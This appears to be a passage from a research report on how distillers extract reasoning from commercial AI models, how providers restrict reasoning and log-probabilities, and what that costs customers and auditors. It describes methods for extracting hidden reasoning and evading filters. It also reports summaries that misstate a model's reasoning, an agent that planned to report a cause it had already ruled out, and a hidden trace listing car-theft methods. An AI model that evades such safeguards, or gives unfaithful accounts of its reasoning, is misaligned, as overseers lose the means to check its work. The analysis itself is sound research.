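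But Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects. If a distiller finds a method that Anthropic's classifiers miss, that extraction goes uncounted and the reduction looks larger than it is. Some distillers may also have paused or moved to another company's models. Anthropic describes the evidence as early.

Anthropic's figure is only a ratio, and the total that distillers can still extract also matters. For illustration, if they used to extract 10 billion reasoning tokens, they would still get between 100 million and 1 billion after the reduction, enough for roughly 16,000 to 160,000 traces of DeepSeek-R1's typical length. Zhang and colleagues trained their students on only 10,000 examples.

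Anthropic's post refers to a fall in "data harvested", while the quotation in Deccan Chronicle refers specifically to reasoning tokens. If only reasoning tokens fell, distillers might be collecting as many answers, summaries and grades as before, and could rebuild the traces from those. Neither company has published evidence on whether the repairs made the distillers' student models worse.

### Later tests by outsiders

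Panfilov and colleagues provide the clearest outside evidence that the original route is closed, since they knew exactly how to use it and failed when they tried again. But they were repeating known attacks. Their paper dates from August, so it can't cover GPT-6.2 Astra or the stricter conversation check that Anthropic applies to accounts created since the 31st.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RECAST*, tried three published extraction methods on Claude Sonnet 5.5, including the one from Panfilov and colleagues, and recovered no reasoning. In one attempt, the service charged for 9,949 tokens and returned only an answer. These results give limited support for the repairs, because the team used only one or two questions per method and reached Claude through an intermediary service that did not pass on encrypted blocks. With no block to send back, they could not test whether Anthropic's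 checks would have rejected it. The other two methods failed because the intermediary limited the use of tools and because a filter blocked text that looked like reasoning. The blocked text may show that output screening worked, though the filter could have belonged to the intermediary.

*Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026), a report from October, suggests that reasoning could also move between models in other ways. It describes a flaw that the security company Xint found in OpenAI's compaction feature, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can continue. The flaw let researchers move reasoning traces from one model to another. A provider that carefully checks every block can therefore still lose traces through another feature that handles the same reasoning, so OpenAI has to protect each feature separately.

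After their three extraction attempts failed, Wang and colleagues rebuilt reasoning traces from Claude's answers alone. They did this for only one mathematics problem and did not train a student model on the result, so their work adds little to the findings of Zhang and colleagues. But none of the checks on blocks can stop this method, because it uses only the answer that every customer receives.

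## Estimating how many more queries a distiller needs

The experiments described so far mostly fix the number of queries and compare the students' scores. The query ratio fixes the score and compares the number of queries:

$$R(s) = \frac{N_{\text{restricted}}(s)}{N_{\text{full}}(s)}$$

Here N(s) is the number of queries needed to bring a given student to score s. No published study appears to have measured this ratio for a commercial model, so the figures below are estimates. For hidden reasoning, they range from about 1, for a distiller who rebuilds the traces and then uses reinforcement learning, to roughly 2 to 6, for one who trains on raw summaries. The second figure could be far higher under less favourable assumptions.

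### Why the ratio depends on the target

Suppose a student's error rate falls towards 15% as it trains on more full traces, but only towards 20% as it trains on more summaries. Suppose also that with N queries, the error rate is above its limit by 20 × √(1,000 / N) percentage points.

| Target score | Queries with full traces | Queries with summaries | Query ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1,778 | 4,000 | 2.25 |
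| 75% | 4,000 | 16,000 | 4 |
| 79% | 11,111 | 400,000 | 36 |
| 80% | 16,000 | No number is enough | Infinite |

The numbers are invented, but they show that the same restriction can have a query ratio of 2.25 or infinity depending on the target score, so a ratio means little unless the target is stated with it. A distiller who wants a decent, cheap model may hardly notice the restriction, while one who wants to match the teacher may never succeed.

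### The nearest measurements

The closest thing to a direct measurement is a simulation in *CoT Information* (2025), a theoretical paper on learning from chains of thought. It measured how many examples a learner needed to reach a given error if it saw only final answers, and how many if it also saw the steps. Over 500 trials, the learner that saw the steps needed on average 100 to 1,000 times fewer examples, in line with the paper's theoretical prediction of about 600.

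This estimate is much too high for a commercial distiller. The simulated learner had to pick the right rule from a set of candidates, and seeing the steps eliminated wrong candidates much faster than seeing only the answers did. A pretrained student can already divide, and its training data probably covered Euclid's algorithm, so it has far fewer candidates to eliminate. The simulation also gave the restricted learner no summaries or worked solutions. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) studies the same comparison in theory, including how the number of examples needed depends on the length of the reasoning, which varies enormously in commercial models.

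Experiments on real language models give only part of the answer. Some compare two kinds of training text at a single number of queries. In *Compress-Distill*, Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) generated about 283,000 correct traces from each of two open teachers, had other models shorten them to 9% to 21% of their original length, and trained students on both versions. Students trained on the full traces scored higher overall in every case, and those trained on the shortened traces made 5% to 49% more errors.

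*Scale or Reason?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef et al., 2025) compared students trained on one teacher's answers to the same prompts, with the teacher's reasoning switched on and off. On open-ended mathematics, a 14-billion-parameter student scored 74.7% after training on the reasoning and 53.6% after training on the plain answers. This gap probably overstates what an API customer loses when the reasoning is hidden, because the answers still come from a model that reasoned. Very small students sometimes did worse with the traces. A 0.5-billion-parameter student trained on a mathematics dataset scored 9.2% with them and 14.5% without, so it would need fewer queries without the traces (a query ratio below 1).

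Other experiments vary the number of examples but use only one kind of text. Combining them with the paired comparisons gives a rough estimate.

### From scores to queries

Suppose a student's error rate E falls as a power of the number of examples N, and a restriction multiplies the error by a constant c:

$$E_{\text{full}} = aN^{-b} \qquad\qquad E_{\text{restricted}} = c\,aN^{-b}$$

The restricted student reaches the other's error when its larger N cancels the c, which gives

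$$R = c^{1/b}$$

The exponent b describes how quickly the student's error falls as it trains on more examples. Halving the error takes four times as many examples if b is 0.5, and 32 times as many if b is 0.2. The smaller b is, the more queries a distiller needs to make up for a restriction.

Anthropic's student models scored 80.4% with full traces and 71.8% with summaries. Their error rates were therefore 19.6% and 28.2%, which gives a ratio c of 1.44. The query ratio is then about 2.1 if the exponent b is 0.5 and 6.2 if b is 0.2. Both values of b are assumptions, and the next table applies them to other comparisons.

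| What replaced the full traces | Error with it | Error with full traces | c | Ratio if b = 0.5 | Ratio if b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (Anthropic, software problems) | 28.2% | 19.6% | 1.44 | 2.1 | 6.2 |
| Summaries (OpenAI, ExploitBench after reinforcement learning) | 73.8% | 64.0% | 1.15 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Shortened traces (Griot and colleagues, 20-billion-parameter student) | 22.4% | 15.6% | 1.44 | 2.1 | 6.1 |
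| Shortened traces (Griot and colleagues, 9-billion-parameter student) | 16.6% | 13.4% | 1.24 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Answers without reasoning (Boizard and colleagues, 14-billion-parameter student) | 46.4% | 25.3% | 1.83 | 3.4 | 21 |

The effect in the OpenAI row looks small because both students still failed most of the test. The 9.8-point gap is a small fraction of their error rates, though it may reflect a large difference in skill on hard problems.

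The calculation for Anthropic also assumes that both students saw the same number of examples, which 许's account of the experiment doesn't establish. If Anthropic gave them the same number of tokens instead, the student trained on summaries saw more examples, because summaries are shorter. If it saw four times as many, the estimates would rise fourfold, to about 8 and 25.

### Measured exponents

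*Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) trained two student models on reasoning collections of different sizes. When the collection had 88,900 examples instead of 16,500, the average score on five tests rose from 71.8% to 79.7% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 77.9% to 80.6% for DeepSeek-Math-7B. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen on traces rebuilt from GPT-5.4 mini's outputs. With 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 queries, Qwen scored 67.0%, 77.6% and 80.8% on MATH500, and 38.8%, 43.7% and 44.5% on JEEBench.

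The first and last points of each curve give an exponent. The final column uses it with Anthropic's c of 1.44.

| Student and test | Range of examples | b | Query ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 | 5,000 to 15,000 | 0.493 | 2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, five tests | 16,500 to 88,900 | 0.195 | 6.5 |
| Qwen, JEEBench | 5,000 to 15,000 | 0.089 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, five tests | 16,500 to 88,900 | 0.077 | 110 |

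Exponents of 0.5 and 0.2 are reasonable assumptions, but so are exponents that put the ratio near 100. None of these exponents comes from software problems or from a student as strong as Anthropic's, and the exponent affects the result more than any other number in the calculation.

The high ratios are also the least reliable. All four curves flatten at the top, so a student gains less from each extra example than a single power law predicts. Fitting the JEEBench exponent to only the last two data points would give a ratio of about 30,000. That figure depends on a gain of 0.8 points, which is less than the difference between two of Zhang and colleagues' scores for what appears to be the same setup. A curve this flat indicates that more queries of the same kind have almost stopped helping, so a distiller would need better questions or a different training method.

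The formula also fails with small amounts of data. It predicts a huge error when N is close to zero, but Qwen scored 71.2% on MATH500 before distillation. Its score fell to 67.0% after training on 5,000 queries, and it needed more queries to exceed 71.2%. Part of the improvement reflected in the exponent of 0.493 was therefore recovery from damage caused by the training.

A fair working estimate is that a distiller who trains on raw summaries needs 2 to 6 times as many queries to reach a score well below the student's limit. Near that limit the ratio could be 100 or infinite, and the published scores aren't enough to determine how near Anthropic's student was.

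### When the distiller rebuilds the traces

Rebuilding the traces lowers the ratio without any additional queries. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher, the Qwen student's error on JEEBench was 56.3% after training on full traces, 63.7% on rebuilt traces and 76.0% on raw summaries. The exponent from the JEEBench curve gives a ratio of about 29 for raw summaries and 4 for rebuilt traces. The figure of 29 may be too low, because the student trained on summaries did worse than the untrained one, and more summaries might have made it worse still. On MATH500, where full traces barely helped, the ratio for rebuilt traces is 1.03.

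Those students were trained without reinforcement learning. When Javaheri and colleagues added it, students trained on rebuilt traces scored about the same on hard mathematics tests as students trained on full traces from the same questions. Both groups needed the same number of queries to reach similar scores, so the ratio is close to 1.

The distiller instead needs more compute. Another model has to reconstruct each trace, and the student needs enough reinforcement learning to make up for errors in the reconstructions. Javaheri and colleagues think reconstruction takes little compute compared with reinforcement learning, which they describe as the most compute-intensive part of training after the base model is complete. But a serious developer would probably do reinforcement learning anyway, so the restriction adds only any extra training that the reconstructed traces require. Nobody has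 published how much that is.

Rebuilt traces can help even in small numbers. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) rebuilt traces from a DeepSeek model's final responses, without summaries, and trained students on 1,250, 2,500 and 5,000 of them. Students trained on the smallest set outperformed the untrained student on all four tests. The largest set gave the best results on three tests, but scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, peaked at 2,500 traces. However, the same fully trained rebuilder produced all three sets, so the experiment varied the number of training examples more than the number of queries a distiller would need.

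OpenAI's result is the main evidence against a ratio of 1 outside mathematics, because full traces kept their advantage after what O'Shei calls lightweight reinforcement learning. But OpenAI compared full traces with raw summaries, so the ratio for rebuilt traces on long security or programming tasks is unknown. It is probably between 1 and the ratio for raw summaries.

### The ratio for log-probabilities

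Withholding log-probabilities probably multiplies the number of queries a distiller needs by between 1 and 3. Busbridge and colleagues found that small students needed about 2.4 times as much text without the teacher's full list of probabilities. If a list of 20 gives 73% of the full list's benefit, as Anshumann and colleagues found, the factor for withholding that shorter list is a little under 2. The factor fell to about 1 with more training data. Both studies used web text as the baseline, so a distiller who has the teacher's own text should lose less.

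On-policy distillation gives a similar figure. Thinking Machines Lab's estimates imply that a distiller with text alone needs 2.8 times as many queries, at 2 million responses compared with about 708,000 responses and scored attempts. But the written grades that Hong and colleagues used imply a ratio of only 0.17, so the distiller without log-probabilities needed fewer queries.

These last two comparisons involve scores for text that the customer supplies, so they don't apply to OpenAI's lists of 20. Withdrawing those lists probably increased the number of queries distillers needed by less than a factor of 2, and not at all if they were already training on text.

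### Queries, tokens, money and the best attainable score

Reports on distillation often give one of four quantities as though it stood for the others.

| Quantity | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Requests to the teacher | Over 16 million exchanges in the three campaigns Anthropic described |
| Tokens harvested | Text the distiller obtains | A 10- to 100-fold fall in extracted reasoning tokens |
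| Money | What the distiller pays for access | $173.28 for 10,000 queries to GPT-5.4 mini |
| Attainable score | How good the student can get | 80.4% with full traces and 71.8% with summaries, at one unstated number of examples |

A fall in training tokens is weak evidence of how many more queries a distiller needs, because the number of tokens can change while the number of queries stays the same. In Griot and colleagues' experiment, students trained on full and shortened traces used answers to the same questions, so the distiller made the same number of queries for each, but the shortened traces contained only 12% to 30% as many training tokens. Boizard and colleagues found that the examples used to train a student on traces were 5 to 20 times as long as plain answers to the same prompts.

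The 10- to 100-fold fall that Deccan Chronicle reported doesn't translate into a query ratio of 10 to 100, because distillers can switch to summaries. Suppose the ratio for summaries is 6, meaning that six summaries are worth as much as one trace. A distiller who can extract only one trace per ten questions then does better to train on the ten summaries. Blocking more extraction can't push the ratio above 6 in this example. The distiller can also train on a mix of traces and summaries. Boizard and colleagues found that when a quarter of the training examples contained reasoning, the student got most of the benefit on open-ended mathematics.

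A distiller's monetary cost depends on the provider's prices and billing rules as well as on the number of queries. According to 许, Anthropic resumed charging on 24 September 2026 for requests that its safeguards block, provided the safeguard's false-alarm rate is below 0.1%. This raises the cost of each trace a distiller extracts, but it doesn't affect someone who collects ordinary answers. 许 also reports that Anthropic turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers. Estimating the number of queries from that figure would require knowing their average length.

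The best attainable score is the hardest of the four to establish. Anthropic's 71.8% comes from one student and one set of summaries, and more queries, rebuilt traces, reinforcement learning or a larger student might have raised it. In Boizard and colleagues' tests, a 7-billion-parameter student trained on plain answers scored 45.0% on open-ended mathematics, compared with 43.7% for a 1.5-billion-parameter student trained on reasoning. The larger student took less computing to train, because its examples were much shorter, and it needed no additional queries. A distiller that already planned to use the largest student it could afford could not switch to a larger one.

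### What ratios of 2, 10 and 100 would cost

Zhang and colleagues paid $173.28 for their 10,000 queries, or 1.73 cents each. GPT-5.4 mini cost $0.75 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, so 1.73 cents would buy about 3,850 output tokens. That is consistent with a hidden trace of about 2,500 tokens plus the question and the answer, so roughly two thirds of the bill was for the hidden trace.

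The table applies this increase in queries to their run and to a campaign of 16 million exchanges, the combined size of the three campaigns that Anthropic reported in February. Those three used about 24,000 accounts, or about 670 exchanges per account, and the last column assumes the same rate.

| Query ratio | Queries in the small run | Cost | Exchanges in the campaign | Cost at the same price | Accounts |
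|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | $173 | 16 million | $277,000 | 24,000 |
| 2 | 20,000 | $347 | 32 million | $554,000 | 48,000 |
| 10 | 100,000 | $1,733 | 160 million | $2.8 million | 240,000 |
| 100 | 1 million | $17,328 | 1.6 billion | $28 million | 2.4 million |

The campaign cost estimates are probably much too low, because GPT-5.4 mini is a small model and agentic programming sessions can be very long. If each exchange cost ten times as much, the total would be $28 million at a ratio of 10 and $277 million at a ratio of 100. But multiplying by the ratio overstates the effect of hiding reasoning on these campaigns, because most of the exchanges probably weren't aimed at hidden reasoning.

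Even at a ratio of 100, the small run would cost less than many companies spend on a single server. The distiller would also need a million suitable examples, but public collections of that size exist. Zhang and colleagues mention one, OpenThoughts3, with 1.2 million. No such collection is large enough for a campaign of 1.6 billion exchanges, so the distiller would have to generate most of the questions and would probably get less from each.

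At campaign scale, a distiller may be limited more by accounts than by money. Needing twice as many queries means finding another 24,000 accounts, and needing ten times as many means finding another 216,000. Anthropic has closed some accounts within two hours of an attack, according to 许. Javaheri and colleagues argue that providers should look for distillation across groups of related queries, because a single query rarely reveals a distiller. A restriction would give providers more related queries to detect if it made the distiller send more, but not if the distiller could get around it with its own computing.

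## Costs to customers, auditors and researchers

Honest users sometimes find these restrictions harder to work around than distillers do. A distiller can train a student model on a reconstructed reasoning trace, but a customer investigating why an agent deleted the wrong file needs the reasoning the agent actually produced. Similarly, someone checking a model wants its actual log-probabilities, not a close approximation.

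### What customers do with log-probabilities

One use of log-probabilities is to measure a model's confidence. Suppose a company uses a model to label incoming emails "urgent" or "routine". The label "urgent" looks the same whether the model gave it a probability of 51% or 99%. With log-probabilities, the company can act on the confident labels and send the doubtful ones to a person. It first has to check the probabilities against real outcomes, because answers with a probability of 90% may not be right 90% of the time.

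Without log-probabilities, the company can ask the same question repeatedly and count the answers. If the true probability is p and the company accepts a standard error of s, the number of queries is

$$n = \frac{p(1-p)}{s^2} = \frac{0.831 \times 0.169}{0.05^2} \approx 56$$

for the toy model's 83.1% on "21" and an error of five percentage points. An API that returns log-probabilities gives the exact figure in one query. The company could also ask the model to state its confidence in words, which is cheap, but the stated number may not match the model's actual probabilities.

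Customers of reasoning models lose less from hidden log-probabilities than it might seem. Once a trace has concluded that the answer is 21, the model gives "21" a probability near 100%, however uncertain it was earlier. To measure that uncertainty, a customer would have to sample several complete traces even if log-probabilities were available. At the 1.73 cents per query that Zhang and colleagues paid for GPT-5.4 mini, 56 samples cost 97 cents per question.

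Log-probabilities also help people find errors, since a date or name that the model wrote with low probability is worth checking. Researchers use them to evaluate models on questions with fixed answers. If a model's probability for the right answer rises from 10% to 40% while a wrong answer stays at 50%, its most likely answer is still wrong, but researchers can see the improvement from the log-probabilities.

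Logit bias lets a customer restrict a classifier to its permitted labels, ban a word or make one slightly more likely. Structured output, which forces a response to fit a given format, can now do much of this, but it can't make a word slightly more likely. Finlayson and colleagues expected that removing logit bias would disappoint many customers, but they had no figures on how many use it.

### Detecting silent changes

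Customers usually have to trust a provider's claim that a model has not changed. Finlayson and colleagues argue that access to logits would let outsiders check this claim, because a model's image (the small space that contains all its outputs) works as a signature.

In the toy model, the logit of "147" always equals the logit of "7" minus twice the logit of "3". Suppose an auditor repeats an old prompt and gets logits of 5, 1, 2 and −3 instead of 4, 2, 1 and 0. The model's behaviour has changed, but −3 still equals 1 − 2 × 2, so the output layer is probably the same. If the last logit were 0 instead, the rule would no longer hold, which would show that the provider had altered the output layer. With a full-size model, the auditor can distinguish several kinds of change.

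| What the auditor finds | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Same logits, same image | No update |
| Different logits, same image | New hidden instructions, or retraining that left the output layer alone |
| An image that differs in only a few directions | A small update of a type called LoRA |
| A different image | Full retraining |

The third row is speculative because Finlayson and colleagues had no efficient method for recognising such an update. They tested the basic idea on Pythia-70M, a small open model. An output from one saved copy of the model fitted that copy's image but not those of copies saved earlier or later in training.

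The same test could show that a company is selling someone else's model as its own. A match would be strong evidence of this, but a mismatch would prove little, because some extra training changes the image.

OpenAI's March 2024 change increased the number of queries such audits require. With the substitute method, which recovers logits from the chosen token alone, Carlini and colleagues needed 3.7 queries per logit instead of 0.25. An auditor needs only slightly more logits per prompt than the model's hidden dimension. For a hidden dimension of 4,096, the first record of the model's image would therefore take about 62 million queries instead of 4.2 million, and each later check about 15,000 instead of 1,000.

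That change is the only provider response that Finlayson and colleagues describe. They report no argument from OpenAI against outside audits, and suggest the company was relying on the remaining method being too inefficient to matter. They acknowledge one danger, that their method makes any technique for copying a model from its full outputs about 25 times cheaper. Even so, they judge that none of the uses they describe is particularly harmful to providers, and conclude that the benefits to customers outweigh the known harms.

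A signature provides limited accountability because it can show that a provider retrained a model it had promised to leave alone, but not whether the new version is less accurate or less safe. An auditor who only wants to know whether anything changed can save the top log-probabilities for a set of prompts and compare them later, allowing for some random variation. This method doesn't need logit bias, but it does need log-probabilities, so it won't work on the Gemini 3 models or on OpenAI's models while they reason.

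### Supervising agents from summaries

An agent's supervisor wants to catch a bad plan before the agent carries it out. O'Shei argues that the reasoning trace, though not always reliable, is often the first sign that an automated process is going wrong, and that hiding it lets a bad process run longer. O'Shei gives no incidents or measurements, but one trace that Panfilov and colleagues decoded illustrates the point.

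A user asked an agent to repair a small operating system that failed to display its welcome text. The agent suspected a startup routine that clears part of the memory, but it checked the addresses and found that the routine could not be erasing the text. Later in the trace, it still planned to tell the user that this routine was the cause, then had doubts again. Anyone who had read the trace would have checked the agent's diagnosis before changing the code.

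They would also have had trouble reading the trace, which is full of broken sentences and stray words such as "marinade" and "overshadow". Panfilov and colleagues found such passages more often in GPT models than in Claude or Gemini, though some of the damage may come from their decoding method. A clear summary of a garbled trace is easier to read, but it hides that the reasoning was garbled.

### How faithful the summaries are

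Panfilov and colleagues estimate that a decoded Claude trace contains about five times as much text as its summary. To see what the summaries changed, they compared them with decoded traces on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. They kept only traces whose decoded length was within 5% of the length the API reported, which left 18 from Claude Opus 4.8 and 15 from GPT-5.6 Sol. They used language models to find possible discrepancies, then read every trace and summary themselves.

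In 9 of the 18 Claude traces, the model stated the answer before deriving it. It had probably seen these public problems before, since it began some traces by calling the question a known AIME problem. A correct answer may therefore come from memory, which is a problem for anyone using these questions to measure reasoning.

In eight of the nine cases, the summary also gave the answer in advance. Panfilov and colleagues treat the ninth as an exception because of one phrase. The model had written "Let me verify by computing", which the summary changed to "Let me set up coordinates", making a check on a remembered answer look like an independent solution. Even that summary opens with the answer, so an attentive reader might have guessed that the model had remembered it.

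Other summaries were worse, misstating the reasoning or leaving it out. In one Claude trace, the model tentatively recalled a value for an area, marked it with a question mark and dropped it. The summary stated an area of 225 as fact, then later gave the correct 507√3, or about 878. In a GPT-5.6 Sol trace, the model counted 1,920 favourable arrangements out of 10,395 and reduced the fraction to 128/693. The summary contained only remarks about how to present the answer, with no mathematics.

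Panfilov and colleagues report a "considerable number" of unfaithful summaries but give no overall rate. Their clearest count, eight disclosures out of nine, is fairly reassuring, but it is very small and statistically compatible with a true disclosure rate anywhere from about 52% to nearly 100%. Competition problems also differ from agentic work, where omitting a doubt about a command could do more damage than omitting a recollection.

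Outsiders can't easily enlarge the sample. Panfilov and colleagues could compare summaries with traces only because of the flaw in the encrypted blocks, which the providers have since fixed. API access for the whole project cost the team about $30,000. Researchers can still summarise the traces of open models, but this doesn't test the summarisers that Anthropic and OpenAI use.

### What hidden reasoning protects

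Some traces contain material that a provider has good reason to withhold. Panfilov and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to think about which cars are easy to steal and why, then to write only advice for manufacturers. The visible answer was harmless, but the decoded trace listed vulnerable makes and described methods of theft. This example is mild because much of the information was already widely known, but the same approach might work for more dangerous subjects.

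A provider could train the model not to think about dangerous information, but developers worry that this would make the reasoning trace less useful for monitoring, as OpenAI argued when it hid o1's reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues accept that there is some value in letting the model reason freely and hiding the reasoning. But they think showing users the full reasoning would be better if safety were the only concern, because many users could then look for bad behaviour, rather than just a small group of safety researchers. Both arguments can hold, because hiding the reasoning works best when the information itself is dangerous, while showing it works best when the danger is in what the agent might do next, as is mostly the case for an agent that edits a company's files.

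Privacy is a weaker reason to hide traces from the customers who generated them. Anthropic notes that encrypted reasoning can contain private information that nobody can see in the transcript. It allows only the original account or a linked one to use an encrypted block, which protects people whose transcripts leak. But customers can't remove a password from text they can't read. In the logs that Panfilov and colleagues collected, 62 API keys would have stayed in the hidden reasoning even if every user had cleaned the visible text perfectly.

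People who publish logs are advised to strip out all encrypted blocks if the agent had access to secrets. This is sensible, but it makes the logs less useful to other researchers. Long agent runs are expensive to repeat, so researchers sometimes publish them for others to resume. Without the blocks, or with blocks tied to another laboratory's account, the model has to continue without its earlier reasoning.

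### The burden of the newer controls

Anthropic's check on earlier messages affects programs that change a conversation in progress. Anthropic says programs commonly do this to shorten old messages and save space, insert reminders for the model, or change the available tools. It expects shortening to be the most common reason customers have to rewrite their software. It offers other ways to shorten conversations and change tools, though both are still in beta. Its own products, such as Claude Code, need no changes.

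Customers who don't want to rewrite anything yet can have the API drop the affected reasoning. Anthropic recommends this only as a temporary measure and warns that it can significantly increase output tokens, presumably because the model has to work things out again, but gives no figure. Customers who leave their conversations unchanged benefit because the API can reuse more of its earlier processing, which makes responses cheaper and faster.

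The filters against extraction also block some legitimate requests. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) points out that customers may have to pay for these even though they get no response. Anthropic charges only where a filter's false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, which sounds negligible for a single question. An agent might make 200 requests in one task, however, and at a rate of 0.1% the chance of at least one false alarm would be

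$$1 - 0.999^{200} \approx 18\%$$

This upper estimate assumes that false alarms occur at random, but they probably cluster among people who ask about the model's reasoning, including developers who are debugging. According to 许, the filters block attempts to have Claude translate its earlier reasoning into another language, which an honest user might also request. Accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning face tighter usage limits, so a developer who retries a wrongly blocked request could face them too.

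Anthropic also reports giving up what it called meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of distillers' traffic, though it published no dollar amount. At an illustrative average of $1 per million tokens, each trillion would be worth $1 million. Anthropic also observed that distillers are paying customers, so a provider that does nothing saves the expense of defending itself and keeps their income. This is a fair point about incentives, and it makes the lost revenue more credible as a sign that Anthropic takes distillation seriously, but it doesn't show that each control justifies the burden on honest customers.

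### Fuller access for some users

Providers have sometimes made exceptions. When Anthropic introduced summaries with Claude 4 in 2025, its documentation told customers who needed the full reasoning to contact its sales team. That route favours large customers over independent researchers. OpenAI has shared raw reasoning through joint research. In 2025, Schoen and colleagues, a team from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, reported some garbled passages similar to those that Panfilov and colleagues later decoded.

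Joint work with a provider gives outsiders much better evidence than a summary does, but the provider chooses its partners and can set conditions. For example, Carlini and colleagues kept GPT-3.5's hidden dimensions secret at OpenAI's request. A similar condition on a study of unfaithful summaries would be more troubling, because customers rely on the summaries.

Panfilov and colleagues suggest that providers might eventually stop encrypting the reasoning of older models. Anyone could then study how traces and summaries differ without a contract or a provider's approval. The traces would also be of little use to distillers once open models had caught up with the older ones, since Zhang and colleagues' student models learned about as much from DeepSeek-R1's public traces as from anything rebuilt from GPT-5.4 mini. Customers supervising the newest agents would still have only summaries.
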